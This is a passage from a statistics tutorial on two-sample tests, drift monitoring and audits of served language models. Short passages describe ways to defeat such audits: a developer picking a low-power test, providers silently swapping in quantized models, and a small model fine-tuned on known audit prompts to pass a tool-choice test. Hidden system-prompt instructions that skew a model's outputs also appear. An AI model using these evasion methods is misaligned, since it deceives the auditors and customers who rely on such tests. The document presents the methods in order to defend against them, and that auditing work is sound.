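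Every test lost power when Linden split the unchanged cases into two groups. The difference was as large as before, but a statistic that compares three groups varies more by chance, which raises the critical value. An auditor who suspects one group should therefore compare it directly with a reference group. To find out which of several groups differs, the auditor can test every pair and correct for the number of tests. Linden suggests Holm's method when even one false alarm would be a serious problem. The method compares the smallest p-value with the significance threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Linden's simulations did not cover these pairwise tests.

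When the weights came from a model of group membership, Anderson-Darling detected even a central difference more often than KS, 78% to 64%. The KS test's false-positive rate fell to 1.8%, which makes it too cautious. Refitting the weights after each shuffle raised the rate too far, to 12.1%.

### Choosing a test in advance

The best choice depends on how people will use the scores and which difference would do harm.

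| Difference that matters | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| One group scores higher or lower across the board | Mann-Whitney |
| Selection rates at a known cut-off | Test for two proportions at that cut-off |
| Selection rates at a cut-off that nobody has fixed yet | KS |
| The share of cases in some band of scores | Kuiper |
| A change in several percent of the scores at either end | Anderson-Darling |
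| A change in the top or bottom 1% | Weighted KS |
| Spread or shape, with few ties | Zhang's ZC or ZA |
| Spread or shape, with rounded scores | Epps-Singleton or HHG |

The KS test has low power against many differences, but D̂ is easy to interpret because it is the largest gap in selection rates between the groups. ZC and Epps-Singleton's W have no such direct meaning. An auditor can use a more powerful test to check whether the groups differ and still report D̂, or the gap at the cut-off in use, to show by how much.

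If several tests seem suitable, the auditor can use the earlier sample-planning simulation to try each one on old data, then pick the test that finds the simulated change most often. The auditor must choose before anyone looks at the held-out scores.

Running several tests on the held-out scores and reporting only the smallest p-value produces too many false alarms. With four tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 20%. It is usually lower, though still above 5%, because tests on the same data tend to agree. This agreement also makes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by four, stricter than necessary.

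Rolke recommends a small set of tests instead of a single one. For continuous data the set is ZC, Epps-Singleton, HHG and Anderson-Darling, and in all 100 problems at least one of the four came within 90% of the best test's power. To combine them, the analyst treats the smallest p-value as a test statistic in its own right:

1. Run all the chosen tests on the real data and record the smallest p-value.
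2. Shuffle the group labels, run all the tests again and record the smallest p-value.
3. Repeat the second step a few thousand times.
4. Report the share of shuffles whose smallest p-value is at or below the real one.

This keeps the false-positive rate at the chosen threshold, however much the tests overlap. Rolke's software includes such an adjustment, but the study does not measure the power of the combined test. For any particular difference, the combined test will have less power than the best test in the set.

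A developer who wants to pass an audit could choose a test that is unlikely to find the difference in question, such as KS for a model that acts only on the top 1% of scores, and then truthfully report a p-value above 0.05. An auditor can prevent this by naming the test, the groups and the threshold before the developer supplies any scores.

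## What can be done when the output is a vector or a text?

All the tests so far need a single number for each case. An empirical CDF gives the share of scores at or below t, but "at or below" has no clear meaning for a list of class probabilities or a paragraph of text. The probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) are neither above nor below (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), because the first entry is higher and the second is lower.

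Analysts can run a KS test on each entry of a vector and correct for the number of tests, or use a test designed for many dimensions. They can also reduce each output to one number, such as the length of a text, and run the KS test on that.

### One KS test for each entry

Suppose a classifier sorts images into K classes and outputs K probabilities for each image. The analyst runs one KS test per class and applies the Bonferroni correction, reporting a difference between the groups only if the smallest p-value is at or below 0.05/K. This keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% however strongly the probabilities depend on one another, which matters because they always add up to 1.

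The earlier formula for the critical value becomes

√(−½ ln(α/(2K))) × √((m + n)/(mn))

and it grows slowly with the number of entries.

| Entries tested (K) | First factor at the 5% level | Increase over a single test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.358 | none |
| 10 | 1.731 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.036 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 2.302 | 70% |

With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so both tests give the same D̂. The analyst needs only one of them, and the correction is unnecessary.

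Testing each entry of a vector separately misses differences in how the entries are related. Suppose a model scores chest X-rays for pneumonia and for fluid around the lungs, and each score is 0.9 for half of the patients in each group and 0.1 for the rest. In group A, the same patients score high on both. In group B, every patient who scores high on one scores low on the other. The KS distance between the groups is zero for both scores, but a hospital that admits patients with two high scores would admit half of group A and nobody from group B.

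### Black-box shift detection

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses a classifier's outputs to detect changes in the mix of cases. In the paper's example, a hospital trains a pneumonia model in August on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom have the disease. The model predicts pneumonia for about 0.1% of patients for months, then for 5% in January. The hospital has the January predictions but no confirmed diagnoses.

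The method assumes label shift, meaning that the share of each class may change but the cases within a class look the same as before. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If a share π of patients has pneumonia, the model flags a share

0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

The flagged share changes exactly when π, the share of patients with pneumonia, changes, and a flagged share of 14% means that π is 5%. A model that flagged half of the patients with pneumonia and half of those without it would flag 50% whatever π was.

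Lipton and colleagues proved the general version. Under label shift, the distribution of predicted labels stays the same if and only if the class shares do, provided that the training data include every class that occurs later and that the model's confusion matrix is invertible. The confusion matrix records how often the model gives each label to cases of each true class. It is not invertible if, for example, the model treats two classes identically. An analyst can then run an ordinary two-sample test on the outputs, and Lipton and colleagues suggest KS, Anderson-Darling or a kernel test. In experiments on MNIST handwritten digits, testing the outputs had more power than kernel tests on the images, and nearly as much as a test that used the true labels.

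An auditor who only wants to know whether two groups receive different outputs needs none of these assumptions. They are needed to conclude that the true class shares differ, because a new X-ray machine, for example, could change the outputs even if the proportion of ill patients stayed the same.

#### The benchmark of simulated shifts

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested the idea on many kinds of change to images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a classifier on the training images, kept 10,000 validation images as a reference and altered a test set of 10,000. Some alterations added noise, rotated or zoomed the images, or made small changes designed to fool the classifier. Others removed images of one class. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned.

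Each method then compared the reference images with between 10 and 10,000 test images at the 5% level. The table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, averaged over five random splits of the data. The kernel tests stop at 1,000 images because the computation they require grows with the square of the sample size.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
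| KS on each class probability | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS on each pixel value | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Chi-squared test on the predicted labels | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Kernel test on class probabilities | 16% | 35% | 50% | not run |
| Kernel test on features from an untrained network | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |

Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that separate KS tests did about as well as kernel tests despite the strict correction. Class probabilities worked much better than predicted labels, probably because rounding 0.51 and 0.99 to the same label discards most of the information.

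The averages combine shifts that are easy to detect with shifts that are nearly impossible to detect. With 10,000 images, the KS tests on class probabilities detected strong noise every time and weak noise 10% of the time. They detected the removal of images from one class 70% of the time, which is about what the critical value implies. Removing a tenth of a class lowers its share from 10% to 9.1%, so the CDF of that class's probability moves by about 0.01, well below the critical value of 0.024 for ten tests with 10,000 images on each side. Removing half of the class moves the CDF by almost 0.05, which is large enough to detect.

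#### The flaw in MNIST's own split

Rabanser and colleagues also ran their tests on the original training and test sets of several image collections. The tests found a difference between MNIST's two sets, which should come from the same population. When they trained a classifier to tell the sets apart, many of the images it was most confident about were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred.

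KS tests on the pixels of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below the Bonferroni threshold of about 0.00006 (0.05 divided by MNIST's 784 pixels). Singling out the sixes after looking at the data would normally require a new test on new images, but this p-value is small enough to survive any reasonable correction. MNIST's makers took the two sets from different writers, with many digits from each writer, so the images are not independent and a KS test will tend to find differences between the sets.

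Rabanser and colleagues check whether a shift is harmful by measuring a model's accuracy on the cases most typical of the new data. On MNIST, they found that the shift did no harm. A significant result on a large benchmark is therefore a reason to look at the images, but not necessarily to retrain the model.

#### What changed with larger models

Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured how often a method gives a shifted batch a higher alarm score than an unshifted one, so 50% is chance. KS tests on the class probabilities from ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, reached 61% with batches of 10 images, 87% with 50 and 99% with 500.

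The paper's own method did better with small batches, scoring 78% with 10 images and 95% with 50. It reduces each output to the model's confidence. It uses the reference images to find the confidence levels that 10%, 20% and so on of ordinary images exceed, then checks whether too few images in the new batch exceed them. Testing one well-chosen feature avoids running 1,000 separate tests and correcting for them.

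The methods also differed in speed. With a million reference images, the new method took less than a thousandth of a second per batch, while the KS tests took 95 seconds. A program can avoid most of those 95 seconds by sorting the reference scores once and looking up each new score in the sorted list.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

The kernel tests in these comparisons use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares whole outputs instead of separate entries. It requires a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how alike two outputs are. If x and x′ are random outputs from group A, and y and y′ from group B, then

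MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average over all such pairs. If both groups' outputs follow the same distribution, a mixed pair is on average as alike as a pair from one group, and the result is zero.

In the X-ray example, let the kernel be 1 if two patients have the same pair of scores and 0 otherwise. Two random patients from the same group match half the time. A patient from group A never matches one from group B, because the groups share no pair of scores. MMD² is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1, although both KS distances were zero.

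The p-value usually comes from a permutation test, typically with 1,000 shuffles plus the real arrangement. The program has to compute the kernel only once for each pair of cases, because every shuffle reuses those values.

*CondRelBench* (2026) compares texts from the medical database PubMed, from Reddit and from a synthetic source, after converting each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. All three pairs of sources have a corrected p-value of 0.002997, which is three times 1/1,001, the smallest p-value that 1,000 shuffles can give. For every pair, the real labels therefore produced a larger MMD² than any shuffle did, but the p-values can't show which sources differ most.

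#### The choice of kernel

For vectors, the usual kernel is the Gaussian,

k(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two vectors. Analysts commonly set σ from the median distance between pairs in the pooled sample. If σ is far too small, nearly every pair has a similarity of 0, and if it is far too large, nearly every pair has a similarity of 1. In both cases the test has little to work with.

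The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, which means that MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) explains this property before using MMD to measure how far model-written text is from human text. The property holds for populations, so a test on samples can still need an impractical number of cases to detect a particular difference. Results also depend on the scale of the entries, so converting probabilities to log-odds can change the result of a Gaussian kernel test, but not of a KS test.

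Applying a Gaussian kernel to embeddings weakens the guarantee, because two different texts can have the same embedding. *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes* (2026) points this out but finds that embeddings work well in practice. With 1,500 cases, its kernel tests on oncology notes found a real difference 83% of the time and reported a difference that wasn't there about 6% of the time.

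Other tests use nearest neighbours instead of a kernel. They count how often the outputs closest to a given output come from its own group. *ASK-NN* (2026) develops such a test for changes in text and notes that the embeddings of successive tokens are strongly dependent, as token entropies can be.

### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

An analyst can also train a model to guess which group an output came from. If it guesses better than chance on new outputs, the groups differ. The classifier two-sample test works as follows when the groups are the same size:

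1. Split each group's outputs into two halves.
2. Train a classifier on one half of each group to separate A from B.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other halves.
4. Compare that accuracy with 50%, using a binomial test.

With 200 outputs in the test halves, accuracy has to reach about 57% to be significant at the 5% level, and with 2,000, about 52%.

The classifier's score is a single number, so an analyst can also run a KS test on the scores in the test halves. The two approaches are closely related. If the classifier assigns outputs with a score of t or less to group A, its accuracy is

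½F(t) + ½(1 − G(t)) = ½ + ½(F(t) − G(t))

The highest accuracy that any cut-off can give is therefore (1 + D)/2, if group B tends to score higher. An accuracy of 57% means a gap of 14 percentage points between the groups' CDFs at that cut-off.

Training the classifier uses half of the data, which reduces the test's power in small samples. In the benchmark of simulated shifts, the classifier test detected 1% of shifts with 10 images, 21% with 100 and 67% with 10,000. But it lets an analyst look at the outputs the classifier was most confident about, as Rabanser and colleagues did with the sixes.

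A classifier can also fail to find a difference that exists. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained text classifiers to distinguish four language models from their quantized versions, which store the weights with fewer bits to save money. They used 10,000 training texts and 1,000 validation texts from each version. All 32 accuracies were between 48.7% and 51.7%, which is what guessing would produce. In an earlier study they cite, the same kind of classifier was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% accurate at telling larger from smaller models in the same series.

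### Testing the text of language models

A customer checking whether a provider still serves the advertised language model often gets only text back, so the test has to work from that text.

#### KS tests on features of the text

*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applied the KS test to simple features of texts. The researchers asked five OpenAI models for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and collected 22,000 texts from each model. For each text, they calculated the word count, sentiment (how positive the wording is), perplexity (how hard the text is for GPT-2, an older language model, to predict) and several other features.

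As a check, they split each model's texts into two halves of 11,000 and compared the perplexities of the halves. The five p-values ranged from 0.23 to 0.90, so there were no false alarms. Between successive models, the KS statistic ranged from 0.18 to 0.52, and the p-values were practically zero.

They then looked for the smallest change the test could detect. They mixed texts from two models and compared pairs of collections whose mixtures differed by a fixed percentage. The table gives the share of pairs the KS test distinguished.

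| Feature | Texts per collection | 5% difference | 3% | 2% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word count | 11,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Word count | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| Sentiment | 22,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Reading ease | 22,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All features, with Bonferroni correction | 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Word count was the best single feature, but nobody could have known that in advance. Testing all the features with a correction for multiple tests did almost as well and did not require choosing one. A KS test extended to three features at once did worse than word count alone and took too long to compute for the smallest differences.

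The two collections in each pair apparently shared most of their texts, because the drops from 97% to 0% are too sharp for separate samples. A KS test at the 5% level should occasionally reject even when nothing has changed. When the mixtures differed by 1%, the KS statistic for perplexity was only 0.003, whereas it would average about 0.008 for two separate samples of 22,000 texts from the same model. If each collection were sampled separately, the test would find a difference near its detection limit only about half the time.

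Dima and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect hidden instructions. They collected 3,000 book reviews from Llama 3 70B, then 3,000 more after adding a line telling the model to ignore the statement that it is the "darkest and saddest" model ever. Individual reviews looked normal, but average sentiment fell from 0.584 to 0.420, with a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵. Telling the model to ignore the statement that it is the brightest and happiest also lowered sentiment, to 0.480. The test detected these changes but could not identify the instructions that caused them.

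The number of outputs needed depends on how much the feature's distribution differs between groups. Villani and colleagues compared token entropy between correct and false answers, and the median KS distance was only 0.1. When they drew between 50 and 10,000 tokens from each kind of answer, the KS test was significant in 65% of 3,200 draws, and for some models and question sets 10,000 tokens were not enough.

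#### A kernel test on whole completions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduced the kernel test that many later audits use as their baseline. The customer sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, and compares the completions with MMD. The kernel is zero for completions of different prompts. For completions of the same prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same token. For example, "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" match at two of three positions.

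A kernel that is nonzero only for identical completions would be characteristic, but it would be of little use in a small sample, where no two completions may be the same. A kernel that counts matching positions also detects partial similarity, but it treats each position separately, like one KS test per entry. Suppose one model writes "red apple" or "green pear" with equal probability, and another writes "red pear" or "green apple" with equal probability. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so MMD is zero although they never write the same phrase.

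Gao and colleagues tested the method on 25 Wikipedia prompts in five languages, with completions of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 completions per prompt, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4% at the 5% level. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets the provider recognize its own text.) Power was much lower against a model stored at half precision, the mildest change. After one pass of fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time.

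In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 services from nine companies that claimed to offer Meta's Llama models. They used a 1% threshold and flagged a service only if its outputs differed from both the full-precision and the half-precision model. Eleven services failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

Cai and colleagues found much lower power in a harder setting. When a provider replaced smaller models with versions quantized to eight bits, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false-positive rate. The test did better on 70-billion-parameter models, but not if the provider answered only 20% of requests with the quantized version. Mixing at that rate makes every difference between the distributions a fifth as large, so the test needs about 25 times as many completions to detect them.

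These results are compatible with the median of 77.4%, which also covers heavier quantization and watermarks. Given these results, a passed audit is weak evidence against mild or occasional substitution.

An auditor who can control the random seed has a stronger method, which checks individual tokens instead of comparing two distributions. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, rerun the provider's output on a trusted copy of the model. The method works only if both sides use the same seed, in which case more than 98% of tokens should match exactly. It could detect four-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens.

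#### Tests on the choice of tools

When language models work as agents, some services return only a tool call, without any text. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares which tools a model picks. Each of its 20 templates lists, in random order, several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. The auditor collects 50 choices per template from the service and 50 from a trusted copy of the model.

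The kernel is 1 if two choices come from the same template and name the same tool, and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of squared differences between the two models' tool shares. Because the prompts are repeated, the permutation test must shuffle the model labels only within each template.

The test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models and produced no false positives when it compared each model with itself. With only 36 such comparisons, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 8%. The test distinguished 94% of pairs with 10 choices per template instead of 50, and 66% with five.

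Gao and colleagues' kernel test did equally well on these comparisons. The tests' results differed when the researchers kept a model's weights the same and added a system prompt, an instruction that the provider places before the user's. The table gives the number of models, out of five, for which each test reported a difference. The rank-based test is the one by Zhu and colleagues described in earlier sections.

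| Added system prompt | Kernel test on text | Rank-based test on text | Test on tool choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| A customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In total, the kernel test flagged 10 of 15 comparisons (67%), the rank-based test 8 (53%) and the tool-choice test 1 (7%). Wang and colleagues count these as false positives, which is correct for an auditor who wants to know whether the provider serves the advertised weights. But the system prompt did change the distribution of the text, so the kernel test gave the right answer for a customer who cares about the text. The rates are rough because they come from only five small models.

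The tool-choice test is also weak against mixing. When a provider answered half of the requests with GPT-4o and half with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test no longer detected a difference. It did detect a small model that the researchers had fine-tuned to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 templates. The small model passed on those templates with a p-value of 1.00 but failed on 12 new ones with a p-value of 0.013. Prompts can therefore leak just as test cases can, so an auditor should keep some of them private.

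### What a test on a feature misses

If the distribution of any feature differs between two groups, the distribution of outputs must differ too. But outputs can also differ in ways the feature doesn't capture. For example, two sets of texts can have the same distribution of word counts although one is accurate and the other is nonsense. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about reducing images to a few numbers, and consider such cases unlikely unless someone constructs them on purpose. However, a provider who knows that a customer tests word counts has a reason to do so.

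Coarse features are especially likely to hide differences between models. On a set of programming tasks, Gao and colleagues compared one company's version of a Llama model with a four-bit version. Both solved fewer than 10% of the tasks, so a test on the pass rate would have found little difference. The kernel test found a large difference, because one version wrote plausible but incorrect code and the other wrote strings of meaningless characters.

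A feature can also create a difference that has little to do with the model. Suppose an auditor asks a model to write references for applicants from two groups, then scores the letters with sentiment software. If the software rates some names or dialects as more negative than others, the KS distance can be large even if readers would find the letters equally warm. The auditor can check for this by scoring matched letters that differ only in name or dialect. If the scores differ, the gap comes at least partly from the software.

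## How are a model's outputs monitored over time?

Credit-scoring teams usually define a default as three missed payments within 12 months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). A lender using this definition has to wait a year to measure its model's accuracy on new loans, but it has the model's scores from the first day. Many organisations therefore monitor the scores for output drift, a change in their distribution over time.

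Most monitors built on the KS test follow the same steps:

1. Choose a reference sample, such as the model's scores on held-out cases from before its launch.
2. Divide the live scores into windows, such as one per day.
3. Compute the KS statistic, or another distance, between each window and the reference.
4. Raise an alarm if the p-value is at or below a threshold, or if the distance exceeds a fixed cut-off.

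### Choosing the reference and the window

A fixed reference shows how far the scores have moved since launch. Some monitors use a rolling reference instead. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025), for example, compares each batch of network data with the batch before it. A rolling reference adapts to lasting changes, so a sudden shift sets off an alarm once instead of every day, but it can miss slow drift. If a model outputs 1,200 scores a day and their CDF moves by 0.005 a day in the same direction, neighbouring days differ by far less than the critical value of 0.055, and the test almost never detects the drift. With a fixed reference of 10,000 scores, the gap is large enough by the eleventh day for the test to detect it at least 80% of the time.

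Longer windows can detect smaller changes but take longer to fill. The table assumes 50 scores an hour, a fixed reference of 10,000 scores and a 5% threshold.

| Window | Scores per window | Smallest significant gap | Change found at least 80% of the time | Expected false alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 50 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 438 |
| One day | 1,200 | 0.042 | 0.054 | 18 |
| One week | 8,400 | 0.020 | 0.026 | 2.6 |
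| Four weeks | 33,600 | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.65 |

An hourly monitor would quickly catch a fault that moves the CDF by 0.3, while a daily one would report it only at the end of the day. Detecting a change of 0.03 takes a weekly window. Long windows also understate changes that start partway through. If the scores change on the last day of a week, the measured gap is about a seventh of its full size, because only a seventh of the window is affected.

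### Repeated testing

If a monitor runs an independent test every day at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. With separate monitors at four sites, there are 120 tests and the chance is 99.8%.

A Bonferroni correction for the 30 tests raises the critical value by 39%. Monitoring often has no planned end, so there may be no fixed number of tests to divide 0.05 by. One solution is to lower the significance threshold every day, to 0.05/(k(k + 1)) on day k. These thresholds add up to less than 0.05 however long the monitor runs, but by the end of the first year the critical value is about twice its usual size.

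It is often more practical to set the threshold by how many false alarms staff can handle. A daily test at a threshold of 1/365 gives one false alarm a year on average, and its critical value is only a third higher than at 5%.

#### The shared reference

Thirty tests against one reference are not independent, because a sampling error in the reference affects all of them. If each window has m cases and the reference has n, the measured gaps on any two days have a correlation of

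m/(m + n)

at any given score. This is 0.5 when the window and reference are the same size, and 0.09 when the reference is ten times larger.

The correlation makes false alarms cluster, so most references give few and an unlucky one gives many. The expected number is still 1.5 in 30 days when averaged over all the references that could have been drawn. With 1,000 cases in each window and in the reference, one reference in 20 has a CDF that is off by at least 0.043 at some point. If that error is near the median, the monitor raises a false alarm on at least 13% of days for as long as the reference stays in use. A larger reference helps, but waiting for two alarms in a row doesn't help much, since the same error causes both.

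### A simulation with four hospital sites

Rafael-Palou and colleagues compared ways of choosing the reference. Their model uses MRI scans to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a breast tumour before surgery. They had 235 predictions for reference and 300 for the simulated live data, from four sources that represented hospitals. They replaced stretches of the live scores with random values to imitate drift, and ran a KS test on each window at the 5% level. They tried 27 combinations of window size, drift strength and drift duration, with 500 simulations for each.

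| Reference | Windows with drift that the test flagged | Windows without drift that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled, one monitor for all sites | 55% | 7% |
| All sites pooled, one monitor per site | 90% | 35% |
| Each site's own earlier predictions | 86% | 14% |
| The first live window at each site | 66% | 20% |
| Pooled reference, gradually adapted to each site | 82% | 21% |

The single monitor missed almost half of the drift, probably because a change at one site is diluted by the other three. Separate monitors with a pooled reference found most of it but raised false alarms in 35% of unchanged windows. A site whose patients differ from the average will differ from a pooled reference even if nothing there has changed.

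Using each site's own reference worked best overall, but the false-alarm rate was still 14%, well above 5%. A likely cause is that two of the sites had only 11 and 14 reference predictions, and the simulation compared every window at those sites with the same few predictions.

The adaptive scheme is meant for sites with no history. It mixes the pooled reference with recent scores from the site and gives the site's scores more weight over time. To keep drifted scores out, it updates the reference only after a window that raises no alarm. It also requires the p-value to be lower than the last one recorded, which seems backwards, since a lower p-value means the window looks less like the reference. Any adaptive reference can also absorb slow drift if each change is too small to raise an alarm.

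Rafael-Palou and colleagues computed their p-values from 1,000 permutations because live data come in small batches, are tested repeatedly and may be autocorrelated. The permutations solve only the small-batch problem. They shuffle single scores instead of blocks, so autocorrelation still causes extra false alarms. Repeated testing still needs a stricter threshold.

The simulation also computes a severity score, the share of hospitals that raise an alarm in the same window. An alarm at one hospital suggests a local cause, such as a new scanner, while alarms at all four suggest a fault in the model or its software.

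### The population stability index

Banks more often monitor their scores with the population stability index (PSI). It divides the range of scores into bins and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = Σ (cᵦ − rᵦ) × ln(cᵦ/rᵦ)

where cᵦ is the share of current cases in bin b, rᵦ is the share of reference cases, and the sum runs over all the bins. Every term is zero or positive, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Here is an example with three bins:

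| Bin | Reference | Current | Difference | ln(current/reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 50% | 35% | −0.15 | −0.357 | 0.0535 |
| Middle scores | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.154 | 0.0077 |
| High scores | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.0405 |

The PSI is 0.102. The largest gap between the CDFs at the bin edges is 0.15, between the low and middle bins.

Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace the name and usual cut-offs of the population stability index (PSI) to a 1994 book by Edward Lewis. A PSI below 0.1 means no action is needed, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the model needs rebuilding. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts the upper cut-off at 0.2 instead.

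#### Why the cut-offs mislead

The cut-offs do not depend on sample size. In the three-bin example, the verdict is "investigate" whatever the number of cases. Chance alone would produce a PSI that large about 8% of the time with 100 cases in each sample, but less than once in a billion times with 1,000 in each.

If nothing has changed, the average PSI in large samples is about

(B − 1) × (1/m + 1/n)

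where B is the number of bins and m and n are the sample sizes. With ten bins, 100 current cases and a very large reference, this is 0.09, almost at the first cut-off. Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the PSI reaches 0.25, the level for rebuilding a model. The table shows their results for ten bins, with a true PSI of 0 and of 0.1.

| Current cases | No change | True PSI of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
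| 50 | 24% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

They conclude that the fixed cut-off leads to rebuilding too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones. The claim about small samples is clearly right. The claim about large samples depends on whether a true PSI of 0.1, well below the conventional threshold of 0.25, should lead to rebuilding.

The convention still allows large changes. With a PSI of 0.1, the CDFs can differ by up to about 0.16 at a bin edge, so a lender could approve 50% of applicants one year and 35% the next, as in the example, and stay just below the cut-off. Changes within a bin don't affect the PSI.

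Empty bins are also a problem because they make the logarithm infinite. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting unusual ship movements, replaces empty shares with one in a million. With that rule, a bin that held 2% of the reference cases and no current cases adds 0.2 to the PSI by itself. If the replacement were one in ten thousand, the bin would add 0.11.

Unlike the KS statistic, the PSI ignores the order of the bins, so it also works for categorical data, such as whether a customer applied online, by phone or at a branch.

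#### False alarms in a month of monitoring

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift, drawing each day's batch from the same census data as the reference. An alarm meant that at least one of the 14 input variables had a PSI above 0.2, computed with ten bins. Alarms occurred on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on 29 days with 100, on 12 with 150, on 1.6 with 200 and on almost none with 300 or more. The formula above shows that, with 50 cases, a single variable exceeds 0.2 by chance at least a third of the time, so at least one of 14 almost always will.

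Singh recommends the KS test as the default for small and moderate batches, but the evidence for its low false-alarm rate is weak. The test raised at most 0.4 false alarms in 30 days, while even one test a day at the 5% level should average 1.5. Ties in the census data may explain part of this. The results are also identical with and without a Bonferroni correction at every batch size, although Singh writes that the correction greatly reduced false alarms.

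### Fixed thresholds on other distances

Like a fixed cut-off on the PSI, a fixed cut-off on the KS statistic D̂ gives false alarms at a rate that depends on the window size. If nothing has changed and the reference is very large, D̂ exceeds 0.1 in about 27% of windows of 100 cases, but almost never in windows of 1,000. D̂ has the advantage that its cut-off can be read as a limit on the change in selection rates.

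The Wasserstein distance is also noisy in small windows. For scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the distance between a window of 100 cases and a very large reference averages about 0.03 even when the scores' distribution hasn't changed. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.1, as they might be for a rare disease, the average is 0.003. A cut-off of 0.02 would therefore set off frequent false alarms for the first model and almost none for the second, so each model needs its own cut-off.

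Relying on p-values alone leads to the opposite problem. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the male share of a customer base goes from 50% to 50.5%, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Their KS test treats the reference shares as exact and gives a p-value of 0.0015. Allowing for the reference's own sampling error would raise it to about 0.025, but either way the test detects a change that few banks would care about. Some banks score millions of customers a month, so their samples can be even larger.

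*Harbormaster* combines the two approaches for its inputs, reporting drift if the PSI is at least 0.25, or if it is at least 0.1 and the KS p-value is below 0.05. The p-value condition filters out noise when the PSI is between 0.1 and 0.25, but it doesn't apply at higher values. A window of 50 cases reaches a PSI of 0.25 about a quarter of the time even when nothing has changed. Requiring a small p-value above 0.25 as well would fix this.

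Potgieter and colleagues instead build a tolerance into the test. The bank chooses the largest acceptable change in any category, such as five percentage points, and the test raises an alarm only if it finds evidence of a larger one. Unlike the equivalence tests described earlier, this test assumes the change is acceptable until there is evidence otherwise, so it rarely raises an alarm on small windows, even when the change is real. A bank can use two tolerances, one for a warning and one for action.

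### A protocol for repeated language-model queries

Companies also monitor how language models describe them. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) sets out a protocol for asking a model the same question many times and recording which brands it recommends. The protocol includes a drift check because a provider can change its servers or safety filters without changing the model's name.

For each combination of prompt and model, the analyst splits the answers into an earlier and a later half and runs three tests. A KS test compares a continuous measure, such as the similarity between answers. The PSI compares how often each brand appears. A count regression compares the average number of brands per answer. The original rule flagged a combination if any of the three tests showed a difference after a Bonferroni correction.

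Żatuchin applied this to 150 answers about Valentine's Day gifts, from five prompts and three models, using KS tests on the number of brands per answer. The KS test flagged none of the 15 combinations of prompt and model, and could not have flagged any, because each half had only five answers. At that size, the smallest possible exact p-value is 2/252, or 0.008, which is above the corrected threshold of 0.05/15, or 0.003. The answers also came from a single 36-minute run, so drift was unlikely. The PSI had a median of 0.63, far above the cut-off for rebuilding a bank's model, but Żatuchin dismisses it as unreliable at this sample size.

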